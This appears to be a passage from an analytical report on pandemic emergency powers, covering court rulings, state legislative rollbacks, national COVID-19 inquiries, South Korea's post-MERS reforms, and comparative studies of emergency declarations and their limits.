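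The majority declined to weigh the government's estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives against the challengers' warning that it would cost billions of dollars and cause hundreds of thousands of resignations, writing that elected officials should do that. In a concurring opinion summarised in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the case was about who holds the power to respond to a pandemic, and that the states and Congress hold it.

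Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan answered in a joint dissent that the virus was plainly a new hazard and a harmful agent, and that nothing in the law requires a danger to exist only at work. They also thought a regulator under an elected president was more accountable than a court. OnLabor's *How Not to Read the OSH Act* adds that the law makes OSHA's findings of grave danger conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.

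On the statute's wording alone, the dissent has the stronger argument. Fire is a hazard at home as well, yet nobody doubts that OSHA may regulate it in factories. The claim of emergency was weaker, because Biden had announced the rule on 9 September, eight weeks before it appeared, and vaccines had been available for most of the year. British ministers had used the same kind of urgent procedure for face covering rules they had announced well in advance.

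### Old words and large powers

Both rulings apply the major questions doctrine. If an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, judges expect Congress to have granted it clearly, and broad or old wording is not enough. In June 2023 the Court used the same approach to stop President Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt under a 2003 law on national emergencies.

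On the day it blocked the OSHA rule, the Court voted five to four to let the government require vaccination for more than 10 million workers in health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. The size of a measure therefore does not settle every case. The health department had long attached patient-safety conditions to those payments, so the mandate "fits neatly within" its powers, as quoted in Howe's *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*. Justice Thomas, dissenting, saw only a "hodgepodge" of minor provisions. An agency seems safest when a new measure resembles its ordinary work, but a one-vote margin is weak support for that conclusion.

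The doctrine creates a problem for emergency law. Legislators use general words because they cannot foresee the next crisis, so a court that later demands specific words defeats much of the purpose of legislating early. The counterargument is that the agencies had time to ask Congress for specific authority and little excuse for not doing so. The eviction ban was almost a year old when the Court ended it, and the OSHA rule came about twenty months into the pandemic.

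That reply is strong for 2021 but would be weak in the first two weeks of an emergency, and neither ruling allows for this difference. The New Zealand judges in *Borrowdale* handled this better by reading an old health law broadly but expecting Parliament to take over in a longer crisis.

### Title 42 and the border

The power over the border probably lasted longest with the least connection to health. A neighbouring section of the 1944 Act, usually called Title 42 after its place in the federal code, lets the government suspend the entry of people from countries that pose a serious danger of introducing disease. In March 2020 the CDC used it to have migrants expelled immediately, in most cases without a chance to claim asylum. Officials carried out well over two million expulsions.

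The order had a health argument behind it at the start, when border stations were crowded, little testing was available and governments everywhere were closing frontiers. Even so, the Associated Press reported in October 2020 that Vice President Mike Pence had pressed the CDC to issue the order after its experts objected. By November 2021 vaccinated tourists could cross the land borders again, while the expulsions continued.

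In April 2022 the CDC decided the order was no longer necessary and set it to end in May. A group of states sued, largely over the cost of more arrivals, and a federal judge kept the order in force because the CDC had skipped public comment. When another judge struck the order down in November, the Supreme Court suspended that ruling. Gorsuch, who had voted against both the eviction ban and the OSHA rule, dissented, writing that the "current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The courts thus kept an emergency health power in force for a year after the agency that held it tried to give it up.

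The expulsions ended on 11 May 2023, when the health emergency declared under section 319 expired. The law behind the expulsions does not require a declared health emergency, but the CDC had written its order to lapse with the section 319 declaration.

### Wisconsin, Michigan and the state legislatures

Governors and state health officers had imposed the lockdowns, and they lost more power than federal agencies did. In Wisconsin the head of the health department, Andrea Palm, extended a stay-at-home order on 16 April 2020 under a law allowing "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The state's Supreme Court struck the order down by four votes to three on 13 May, and bars opened the same evening. The majority held that an order binding everyone was a rule, and that rules must go through a procedure in which legislators can suspend them. In March 2021 the court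 also stopped the governor, Tony Evers, from declaring repeated emergencies over the same pandemic without the legislature's approval.

Michigan had a 1976 emergency law that required the legislature's consent after 28 days and a 1945 law that had no time limit. When legislators refused to extend the emergency beyond 30 April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under the 1945 law. On 2 October the Michigan Supreme Court held, again by four to three, that this law gave the governor too much legislative power, but within days the state health director had reissued many of the restrictions under a separate public health code. The legislature repealed the 1945 law the following year after a citizens' petition.

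Kaiser Health News reviewed hundreds of bills for *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* (2021) and counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened officials' authority over public health. Idaho let county commissioners veto countywide health orders. Kansas and Tennessee let school boards rather than health officers decide whether to close schools.

### A correction or a loss of capacity

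The United States never set up a national commission on COVID-19, so most of the correction came from judges and state legislators, and there is a good case that this was healthy. Michigan's 1945 Act let the governor rule by order for as long as the governor saw fit, much like the 1932 New Zealand law that governments later used against strikers. Requiring the legislature to approve an emergency after a month or two is ordinary good drafting, and McLean's checklist would set a stricter standard. Losing an order also did not always bring disaster. Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Did the Wisconsin Supreme Court Restart a COVID-19 Epidemic?*, found no detectable effect on distancing, cases or deaths in the fortnight after the Wisconsin ruling, although that is a short period and several counties had quickly issued their own orders.

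Public health officials mostly see the new limits as a loss. Legislators wrote many of them in anger at COVID-19 measures, but the limits generally apply to every disease, including far deadlier ones. Returning decisions to legislators also works only if they act, and Wisconsin's legislature passed no bills between mid-April 2020 and the following January.

Each of the two readings fits a different kind of law. A law that requires a vote to continue an order leaves the first response intact and makes someone justify extending it. A law that bans a measure outright, or gives a veto to a county board with no medical advice, removes the measure on the first day, when nobody yet knows what the disease does. The first kind of law is better, but it still needs a way to call legislators back, because most state legislatures sit for only part of the year and Texas's holds a regular session only every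 other year.

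## What the inquiries changed

South Korea's legislature rewrote the infectious disease law within seven weeks of the country's first MERS case in 2015, and the new powers were in place when COVID-19 arrived. No inquiry into COVID-19 has yet had a comparable effect. Several have explained in detail what went wrong, but governments have only partly adopted their recommendations. There is little sign that the prospect of an inquiry made leaders more careful during the pandemic.

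### Five inquiries compared

| Inquiry | Who set it up | Power to compel evidence | First and final reports | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry | Prime Minister, June 2022 | Yes | July 2024; last three due in the first half of 2027 | 39 in the first three reports |
| New Zealand Royal Commission | Government, December 2022 | Yes | November 2024; March 2026 | 63 in two phases |
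| Australian COVID-19 Response Inquiry | Prime Minister, September 2023 | No | One report, October 2024 | 9, divided into 26 actions |
| Swedish Coronavirus Commission | Government, June 2020 | No | December 2020; February 2022 | 11 main lessons in the final report |
| US House select subcommittee | House of Representatives, relaunched in early 2023 | Yes | Final report, December 2024 | Spread through more than 500 pages |

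The British inquiry is by far the most elaborate. It has ten modules and held hearings from June 2023 to March 2026, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024). It had cost £204 million by the end of 2025. Government departments had spent another £111 million responding to it by September 2025, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Covid-19 Inquiry* (Thomas-Symonds, 2026). In early 2026 they still had the equivalent of 111 full-time staff working on the response, according to the UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry response costs for Quarter 4 25/26*.

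A legal power to demand documents helps most when the government resists. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the UK Inquiry Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, and lost. New Zealand's Royal Commission had similar powers but used them cautiously. When Jacinda Ardern and other former ministers declined to appear at public hearings in 2025, it did not summon them, because they had already given evidence in private.

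Whoever sets up an inquiry also decides what it may examine. Australia's federal government excluded decisions that states had made on their own from its inquiry, although the states had imposed most of the lockdowns and closed their borders to each other. In New Zealand, a new coalition government added a second phase to the Royal Commission in 2024, with more attention to vaccine mandates and the later lockdowns.

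The American inquiry split along party lines. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2022 would have created an independent national commission like the 9/11 Commission, but Congress left it out of the package it passed that December. The nearest substitute was a House panel that Democrats had created in 2020 to examine the Trump administration's response. After Republicans won the House, they appointed a new chair and shifted the panel's focus mainly to the origin of the virus and the conduct of federal health officials. Its final report concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory, and the Democratic members published their own report. The panel obtained important documents, but neither party had much reason to accept the other's conclusions as a basis for new law.

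### Sweden's missing powers

Sweden entered the pandemic with very little emergency law. Its constitution provides special powers for war but not for a peacetime crisis. The Communicable Diseases Act dealt mainly with infected individuals. It also required measures to be based on science and "proven experience", but nobody had proven experience with a new virus. The government could limit public gatherings, but it had no general power to close shops and gyms or confine the population.

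In April 2020 Sweden's parliament passed a temporary law that allowed the government to close businesses and transport hubs, subject to immediate parliamentary review. The government never used it, and it expired at the end of June. The Swedish Coronavirus Commission (2022) thought ministers should have started on a replacement as soon as they found the law difficult to use, but they waited until August. The replacement, the temporary Pandemic Act, took effect in January 2021 only because officials rushed to finish it in late December, well into the second wave. It allowed limits on visitor numbers and opening hours, and closures if those limits were not enough.

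The Swedish Government (2020) instructed the Commission to evaluate the measures taken at every level of government and propose improvements by 28 February 2022. Mats Melin, a former judge on the country's highest administrative court, chaired it. The first report, on the care of older people, came out in December 2020, while infections were still rising. Its key finding was that Sweden had failed to protect the elderly (The Local, *What's the coronavirus commission?*). For the second report, the Commission drew on a research programme with about thirty outside researchers (Swedish Coronavirus Commission, *Sweden in the pandemic*, 2021).

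In its final report, the Commission considered Sweden's reliance on voluntary advice "fundamentally correct", because people kept more of their freedom than in many other countries. But it thought the measures of February and March 2020 were too few and too late. In its view, people returning from skiing holidays in late February should have been clearly told to stay at home for at least seven days. By mid-March the government should have temporarily banned entry to the country and closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor venues. The Commission thought a legal basis for those closures should have existed by then, and it blamed earlier governments for putting off a review of the constitution's crisis powers.

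Gaps in the law only partly explained the government's caution. The Public Health Agency wanted evidence before it would recommend strict measures, and ministers accepted its assessments mostly without question until late autumn. Yet on 11 March, a day after the agency raised its estimate of the risk of community spread to very high, the same ministers agreed on an emergency budget, the first of several. They accepted that some of the support would miss its target, and in the end used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for 2020. Uncertainty about the virus therefore can't have been the whole reason for their caution over strict measures, since they were willing to act early and adjust later on economic support.

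The Commission accepted that Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021, as defenders of its approach can point out, and was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. But at times in the spring of 2020 Sweden's death rate was among the highest in Europe, and the two-year figure doesn't rule out that a stricter start would have saved lives.

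### South Korea between MERS and COVID-19

On 20 May 2015 South Korea confirmed MERS in a man who had returned from the Middle East and visited several hospitals before anyone identified the disease. The virus spread mostly inside hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, so people kept visiting them without knowing the risk.

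Legislators acted before the outbreak was over. The amended Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act took effect in early July, and with its implementing rules it did two things:

- Health authorities could obtain the identity, medical and travel records, card payments and phone location of patients and people they suspected of being infected, without a court warrant. They had to tell those people and delete the data once it had served its purpose.
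- During a serious outbreak, the authorities had to publish where patients had been and which hospitals had treated them.

In January 2016 South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, criticised officials for tracing too few contacts during the MERS outbreak and for keeping the names of affected hospitals secret. It called for disciplinary action against 16 officials, which none of the five COVID-19 inquiries had the power to order. The government raised the rank of the head of its disease control agency. Regulators also gained a procedure for authorising new tests in an emergency before full approval, because laboratories had been short of usable kits during the outbreak.

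South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. Within a week officials had asked companies to develop tests, and on 4 February regulators authorised the first commercial kit. A large cluster around a church in Daegu pushed daily new cases to 909 on 29 February, but by mid-March they had fallen to around 100 without a national stay-at-home order. By the end of April fewer than 250 people had died in a country of more than 50 million.

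The reform of testing probably contributed more to this than the powers over data. The United Kingdom also had a reliable test in January 2020, but it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and stopped widespread community testing in March, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. South Korea had settled in advance how private laboratories and manufacturers would take part. The law may not explain all of it, because South Korea also had trained contact tracers and a public that remembered MERS, and the new threat was another coronavirus. A reform designed so closely around the last outbreak might have done less against a different kind of disease.

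The rules on publishing patients' movements soon caused harm. Local authorities posted each patient's route with times, age and sex, and strangers worked out who the patients were and speculated about their private lives. The National Human Rights Commission objected in March 2020, and the disease control agency then told local authorities to leave out identifying details. In May, after an outbreak in nightclubs in Seoul's Itaewon district, the authorities obtained phone data on more than 10,000 people who had been in the area. Several of the clubs had mainly gay customers, who feared being outed to their families and employers.

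Civil liberties groups challenged the Itaewon data collection in the Constitutional Court. On 25 April 2024, after almost four years, the court upheld the provision on collecting data. It accepted that fast tracing served a legitimate purpose and that the law contained safeguards. It dismissed the complaint about the Itaewon collection itself, which had long since ended. The court left open whether having been in the neighbourhood is enough for a person to count as "suspected of being infected". Legislators, acting within weeks of a scandal, had fixed the secrecy it exposed but had given much less thought to the danger of publishing too much.

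### What happened to the recommendations

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks each institution to publish its response within six months and, according to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, follows up if none arrives. Ministers in London met that deadline for each of the first four reports, though publishing a response is easier than carrying out reforms.

Hallett's first report made ten recommendations. The most important, she said, was to create an independent statutory body to advise on and assess the country's readiness for emergencies. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers agreed "broadly" with the report but avoided creating the body. They preferred changes within their own control. By July 2025 the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) listed the recommendation to simplify the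 structures for emergency planning as closed.

The second report's 19 recommendations met a similar response. The UK Government said it had already changed its guidance so that scientific advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would join expert meetings from the start of an emergency. It agreed to make formal arrangements for replacing a prime minister who falls ill. But it refused to make children's rights impact assessments a legal duty, arguing that they could become mechanical. That concern is reasonable, but a department in a hurry is likely to drop voluntary assessments first.

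The government also held a large pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025, as the first report had recommended. Hallett had asked for the findings of such exercises within three months. The government promised them for winter 2026, about a year after the exercise ended.

Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, a campaign group, assessed 36 recommendations from the first three reports. It judged 11 to be on track, 19 to lack a full commitment or the necessary action, and 6 to be rejected (Care Rights UK, *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*). The three reports made 39 recommendations in all, including the ten that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) announced in March, but some were not for ministers in London. The group wants every recommendation carried out, and the third report was only months old at the time of the assessment. Still, the result is no worse than usual. The group cites research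 on about 30 earlier British inquiries into healthcare scandals, which found evidence that institutions had carried out only around 300 of more than 1,400 recommendations.

Progress is not much faster elsewhere in the United Kingdom. Two years after the first report, the Scottish Government acknowledged in *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) that it still had some of the report's recommendations to deliver.

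Australia's inquiry advanced the government's existing plan for a national Centre for Disease Control. The governing Labor Party had promised the centre before the 2022 election, and an interim version opened ten months before the inquiry reported. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, in *Covid-19 Inquiry*, describe setting up the centre as one of Australia's first actions after the inquiry. The inquiry strengthened the case for funding and a permanent statute, and the centre became an independent agency in January 2026.

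Counting the recommendations Sweden adopted would mean little, because several of the Commission's main proposals were for further investigation. It called for a cross-party committee on the principles and organisation of crisis management, and for new deliberations on reforming regional government.

### No power to punish or bind

British law bars a public inquiry from deciding anyone's civil or criminal liability. The UK Inquiry found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials in the buying of medical equipment, but found that the priority lane for some suppliers was unfair. MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office, a separate body that can prosecute, had received 195 referrals of suspected fraud. The Swedish Commission held the former head of the Public Health Agency responsible for the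 weak early measures and said the government could not escape ultimate responsibility, but it took no position on legal accountability.

This restriction is justified because witnesses who fear prosecution say less, and deciding guilt requires a proper trial. But it means that people harmed by a decision get an explanation and perhaps a recommendation of redress, while compensation still depends on the government or a court.

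An inquiry also cannot bind later governments. After the December 2004 tsunami killed hundreds of Swedish tourists, a Disaster Commission urged Sweden to act early under uncertainty and to have a clear centre of command in a crisis. The Coronavirus Commission recommended much the same about fifteen years later. In between, the government moved its crisis coordination secretariat from the Prime Minister's Office to the Ministry of Justice, where it could not obtain information directly from the health agencies. The 2009 influenza pandemic also exposed weaknesses in Sweden's preparations that successive governments did not fix.

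### Does the prospect of an inquiry discipline leaders?

The argument for deterrence is that ministers who expect to explain their decisions under oath are likely to consult more widely, keep better records and avoid obvious misconduct. Careful behaviour leaves little trace, so a lack of examples doesn't disprove the argument.

Sweden offers the best test of whether an ongoing inquiry changes how ministers act, because ministers there knew from June 2020 that a commission was examining them. They still waited until August to begin work on the pandemic law. On 8 October they received information suggesting that the situation could become worse than the Public Health Agency's worst-case scenario, but they took few further steps. They did not request regular forecasts until late November. Their leadership improved that winter, when they imposed some measures before the agency asked for them,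 but rising infections explain this at least as well as fear of the commission.

British ministers had a similar warning in July 2020, when Johnson told Parliament that there would be an independent inquiry. Yet many of the spring's failings recurred that autumn. According to Civil Service World, Hallett called this "inexcusable" given how early experts had predicted a second wave. Some of the Downing Street gatherings that broke lockdown rules also took place after Johnson's promise.

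The evidence on record-keeping is worse. In April 2021, a few weeks before Johnson announced when the inquiry would start, his principal private secretary, Martin Reynolds, turned on disappearing messages in a WhatsApp group used to brief Johnson. Reynolds later said he could not remember why, but may have been worried about leaks. Nicola Sturgeon promised in August 2021 that an inquiry would have access to her messages, but told the UK Inquiry in 2024 that she had deleted them and that the official record contained everything important. In the United States, David Morens, an adviser at the National Institutes of Health, described in emails obtained by the House subcommittee how to keep messages out of reach of freedom of information requests.

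These cases show that the expectation of scrutiny was not enough to preserve messages. They don't prove that an approaching inquiry caused people to delete them, and in Morens's case the concern was public records law. Sweden's Commission had trouble even without deletions, because the Government Offices were at first so reluctant to help that the Commission could not tell which documents they were withholding and which had never existed.

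The clearer evidence that the inquiries changed practice comes from Scotland, where the government decided to stop using WhatsApp for official business after the disclosures about deleted messages. Two other examples are weaker evidence. The British government began publishing its main scientific committee's advice on 29 May 2020, but that was before Johnson had promised an inquiry. New Zealand's Royal Commission found that lockdown decisions had closely followed the advice ministers received, but nothing links that practice to an inquiry.

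Inquiries seem to do more to improve record-keeping rules for the next crisis than to improve behaviour in the current one. Delay weakens any deterrent. Hallett's main report on decision-making appeared more than three years after Johnson resigned. Duties that apply during the emergency look more promising because they don't rely on a minister worrying about an investigation years away. The Swedish Commission, for example, proposed that a designated person take notes at every important meeting where formal minutes are impossible.

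### Two years or five

Early inquiries soon concluded that governments had acted too late. In October 2021, the Swedish Commission's second report found that the authorities had done too little, too late (Carey, 2021, *Sweden did ‘too little, too late’ as pandemic swept country*). The same month, two House of Commons committees criticised the British government for delaying its first lockdown, and Hallett reached the same conclusion four years later.

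The extra years gave the later inquiries more evidence. The UK Inquiry obtained private messages and internal legal advice that the committees had not seen, including the briefing note on why ministers should avoid the Civil Contingencies Act. New Zealand's Royal Commission could follow the effects of vaccine mandates on employment into 2024. Later events can also change an inquiry's conclusions. An evaluation of Sweden that stopped in mid-2020 would have missed how well it later compared with the rest of Europe. The Swedish Commission called its final report "a provisional balancing of the books" and had been unable to assess the Omicron wave.

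The early reports were more useful for changing emergency law. A legislature needs to know fairly soon which power was missing and which safeguard failed, and it can learn both without reading every message. Hallett recommended tighter control of urgent regulations more than five and a half years after the first lockdown, and the government that had to respond had not made those regulations. South Korea changed its law before finishing its investigations, so the powers were in place but the privacy problems were still unresolved in 2020.

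A better sequence would be a short review within a year or two, confined to powers and procedures, followed by a full inquiry with authority to compel evidence. New Zealand's Royal Commission recommended that some checking start even earlier, while a severe pandemic was still under way. As Baker and colleagues set out, either the law would require regular reports to Parliament on whether the strategy still made sense, or an independent board would publish its own reviews. Either option could help the government correct a mistake while it was still affecting people.

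## What the cases show about emergency powers granted in advance

In all seven cases, officials had some usable emergency power before the crisis began. Most of the serious failures came later, when they delayed using it, applied it to other purposes or kept it too long.

| Case | Did the power exist? | Did they use it in time? | Did it stay within its purpose? | Did it end? | Who corrected the errors? |
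|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, COVID-19 | Yes, but only to warn and advise | About eight days late; most governments then waited until March | Yes | Yes, in May 2023 | Member states, with amendments in force from September 2025 |
| WHO, Ebola 2026 | Yes, since 2007 | Yes, though the virus had already spread undetected | Yes, but some states went beyond the WHO's advice | No | Kenya's High Court suspended a quarantine site; the entry bans brought no penalty |
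| United Kingdom | Yes, though a court confirmed it only in late 2020 | No | Mostly, but ministers treated some rules as urgent without good reason | The restrictions did; the 1984 Act has no end date | An inquiry proposed limits in 2025; ministers have not committed to them |
| New Zealand | Yes | The lockdown was prompt, but the legal order came nine days late | The lockdown did; some vaccine mandates did not | Yes, in November 2024 | The High Court, more than four months after the gap closed |
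| Spain | Disputed: no under the 2021 ruling, probably yes since 2024 | Confinement began with the declaration | Yes | Yes, in June 2020 and May 2021 | The Constitutional Court, after the first alarm had ended |
| Hungary | Probably, though the constitution did not mention epidemics | Yes | No | Only in May 2026, and some decrees became permanent law | Voters, in April 2026 |
| United States | Yes for money and waivers, no for a national lockdown | Health emergency in January, presidential ones in March | Often not, especially at the border | The COVID-19 declarations did, in 2023 | The Supreme Court, after 69 days for the vaccine rule and almost a year for the eviction ban |

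Governments tended to use emergency powers for other purposes the longer the powers lasted, as with Hungary's decrees and the American border expulsions. Britain was an exception, since ministers kept making emergency rules for two years and the rules still dealt with the virus.

### Which governments declared emergencies

Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of a law from everything else about a country. Larger studies help, but many of them count formal emergency declarations, and a government can impose a lockdown without one.

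Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, tracked 180 states day by day from 1 January to 12 June 2020. Of these, 101 declared a state of emergency, nearly all between early March and early April. In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, governments were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had done so. The most robust result was that weak democracies were more likely to declare one than strong democracies or autocracies. The number of deaths made no significant difference, and 50 states declared an emergency before anyone there had died of COVID-19.

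Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different*, analysed 158 countries up to 10 May 2020, by which time 99 governments had declared an emergency. They scored constitutions on how hard it is to declare an emergency and on the powers the executive gains by doing so, such as suspending rights, expropriating property or censoring the media. Greater powers strongly predicted declarations, but the difficulty of declaring an emergency had no significant effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that governments had behaved "like power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

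The point about severity is overstated, because in their own results governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when more infections were reported. The link with extra powers also has an innocent explanation, since governments have little reason to declare an emergency that gives them no useful powers. The link also doesn't show that writing emergency clauses tempts governments to declare emergencies. In earlier work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries without such clauses declared emergencies more often than countries with them.

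Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, scored 144 countries on violations of democratic standards in their pandemic responses from March 2020 to June 2021. Their index combines seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on legislatures. Judged by their worst quarter, 44 countries committed major violations, 57 moderate ones, 30 minor ones and 13 none. Thirty-five of the major or moderate violators were democracies.

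The most common problem was major limits on media freedom, which 98 governments imposed in at least one quarter. But Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that had not.

### Speed

South Korea's fast approval of tests, under a procedure created after MERS, best supports the claim that existing powers made governments faster. Sweden's long wait for a pandemic law also supports it.

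The United Kingdom is the main evidence against the claim, because ministers were using the 1984 Act about six weeks before they imposed a lockdown under it. They also had warning from the country's first recorded case, on 29 January. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* cites that date to question whether the government needed to rush through a new Act.

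Research on how quickly governments responded to COVID-19 suggests that vulnerability and imitation mattered a good deal. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit studied when 31 European governments closed schools, imposed lockdowns and declared emergencies. According to Leiden University (2020), they found that countries with more capable governments, more freedom and higher social trust were generally slower to act. *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which covers 124 countries, found that governments with weaker health systems and older populations tended to start lockdown measures sooner. Whatever powers the law gives it, a government has more reason to act early if it expects its hospitals to fail. Wealthy countries also copied each other's restrictions, as Ratio's *What drives OECD countries to adopt COVID-19 restrictive policies* explains.

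*Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) found that democracies locked down faster than autocracies across 188 countries. This can be consistent with the European result, which came largely from comparing democracies with one another. The 188-country finding counts against the idea that a leader with fewer legal constraints will act sooner.

These studies deal mainly with political systems, health systems and imitation, so they are only indirect evidence about emergency law. Comparing individual countries is also difficult because they differ in other ways. South Koreans remembered MERS, for example, and although New Zealand and the United Kingdom are both island states, *The Politics of Exceptionalism* points out that everyday travel in and out of them differs vastly. At most, the cases show that a ready-made power saves time once leaders have decided to act.

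### Strict safeguards and easier laws

The United Kingdom best supports the claim that stricter safeguards pushed governments towards weaker laws. Officials there warned ministers that the Civil Contingencies Act would bring repeated parliamentary scrutiny. Hungary's switch to a medical emergency in June 2020 also supports the claim. Spain fits less well, because opposition leaders had asked for the same level of emergency that the government chose.

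New Zealand, by contrast, increased Parliament's control. At first, a health official could issue orders without a vote in Parliament. Within two months of the lockdown, the government replaced that power with ministerial orders that lapsed unless Parliament approved them.

The wider evidence is mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no evidence that countries with demanding procedures for declaring an emergency declared fewer of them, but they did find that governments used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring one. Among democracies where the executive had little power to legislate by decree, 79 percent declared an emergency. Where that power was strong, the share was 41 percent if an emergency would have added few powers and 60 percent if it would have added many. Autocracies followed no consistent pattern.

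India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. Ministers may have wanted to avoid the word "emergency" as much as the scrutiny, because states of emergency are extremely unpopular in India after past abuse.

Governments can also ignore a safeguard. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 as unconstitutional. A declaration was more likely to be unconstitutional if a second chamber of parliament had to approve it, possibly because the extra step is one more rule that a hurried government can break.

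Relying on ordinary law is not suspicious in itself. WFD, a British body that supports democracy abroad, argues that governments can commit abuses using only ordinary legislation, and that declaring an emergency does not prove abuse. Lex-Atlas' *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) classifies 47 jurisdictions by the kind of emergency declaration they made. Fourteen made none, including Norway and China. Nineteen declared an emergency under a statute, five under the constitution and nine under both. The categories are rough, since Hungary is listed under statutes although its government invoked the constitution.

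There is some evidence that governments behaved better when they formally suspended their treaty obligations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic (2024)* followed 139 countries week by week from March 2020 to June 2021. Among states at high risk of democratic decline, those that formally suspended obligations were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies. Governments that care about their reputation probably both give formal notice and avoid such policies, so the notice itself may have changed little.

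A strict law therefore protects people only if no looser law allows the same measures. Either relaxing the strict law or tightening the looser one would remove the temptation to avoid the strict law, but only tightening the looser one keeps the protection.

### Expiry dates

Spain's first state of alarm is the best example of a time limit that worked, because a government without a majority had to keep winning votes to extend it. Hungary is the clearest example of failure, because the governing coalition controlled every vote on renewal. American health secretaries could renew emergency declarations without a vote.

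New Zealand's COVID-19 Act expired as planned, but the border quarantine had ended more than two years earlier, so the Act's expiry date had little to do with when people could again enter the country without quarantining.

Most of the emergency declarations in the Lex-Atlas dataset were written with an automatic end date, as were a large majority of the special COVID-19 statutes. The limits on declarations ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland, while Brazil tied its declaration to the WHO's, so an official abroad partly controlled its timing. Time limits were less common in a wider group of countries, where the New Statesman (2021) reported that 35.4 percent had set no clearly defined limit on how long their restrictions would last.

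Abuses declined over time. Kolvani and colleagues counted 37 countries with major violations in the second quarter of 2020 and 19 a year later, while the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. Expiring rules may have contributed, but so may court rulings, public pressure and better knowledge of the virus. Malawi set no time limit on some of its measures, yet for most of the period it had no other recorded violation.

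How well an expiry date limits emergency powers depends on election results as much as on drafting, so a clause that works in one parliament can be useless after the next election.

### Courts and timing

In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, a summary of their survey of more than 100 countries, Ginsburg and Versteeg describe how judges insisted on proper procedure for declaring emergencies, weighed restrictions against public health, sometimes ordered governments to do more about the virus, and supervised decisions to postpone elections. Court review remained available in all but six of the jurisdictions Lex-Atlas covers.

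Even where courts could review emergency measures, they acted quickly enough to matter mainly when the case was about procedure or when they could suspend a measure before deciding the whole case. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled the dissolution illegal the next month. Malawi's courts ruled against a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. The cases on the American vaccine rule and the Kenyan quarantine site also fit this pattern.

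By contrast, the New Zealand and Spanish lockdown rulings came too late to release anyone from confinement. El Salvador shows that prompt rulings are not enough. Its courts ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests and detentions, and he defied them. In May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved, according to Kolvani and colleagues.

Some scholars rate the courts much lower than Ginsburg and Versteeg do. Abiri and Guidi, who call for a "pandemic constitution", argue that judges had no recent precedents to guide them and "reacted incoherently and ineffectively". *Emergency Powers During a Viral Pandemic* describes American courts as deferential at first. In *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, a study by Gárdos-Orosz published in January 2026 compared Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All four constitutions kept judicial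 review in place during emergencies, but the courts' performance and impact varied considerably. Bjørnskov and Voigt add that dozens of lawsuits against a government may be a sign of frequent overreach as well as of effective courts.

A fast ruling can also be a mistake. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts made governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules useful against the virus. American courts prolonged the border expulsions against the health agency's wishes.

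The favourable results may not apply to every kind of emergency. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that a pandemic moves more slowly than a security crisis, and that the government needs information and help from many local bodies. So judges and legislators have time to intervene and something to contribute, which may not be true in an emergency that lasts a few days.

### Legality and public acceptance

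People do not always accept lawful measures or reject unlawful ones. New Zealanders largely obeyed an instruction to stay at home, although it had no legal basis for nine days. American governors mostly acted under state statutes, yet many people resisted their orders. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss 2021) suggests that part of the resistance arose because those statutes let governors make nearly all the rules alone. Acceptance is also a poor test of whether a government is abusing a power, since Hungarians re-elected their government in 2022 after two years of emergency decrees.

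Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher where the rule of law was stronger and emergency provisions were more permissive. Their earlier study with Khesali had found that, for emergencies in general, unlawful ones were less likely in democracies. Governments used to public trust may act first and check the law afterwards, which is roughly what happened in New Zealand. Mistakes may also be easier to detect in countries with independent courts and a free press.

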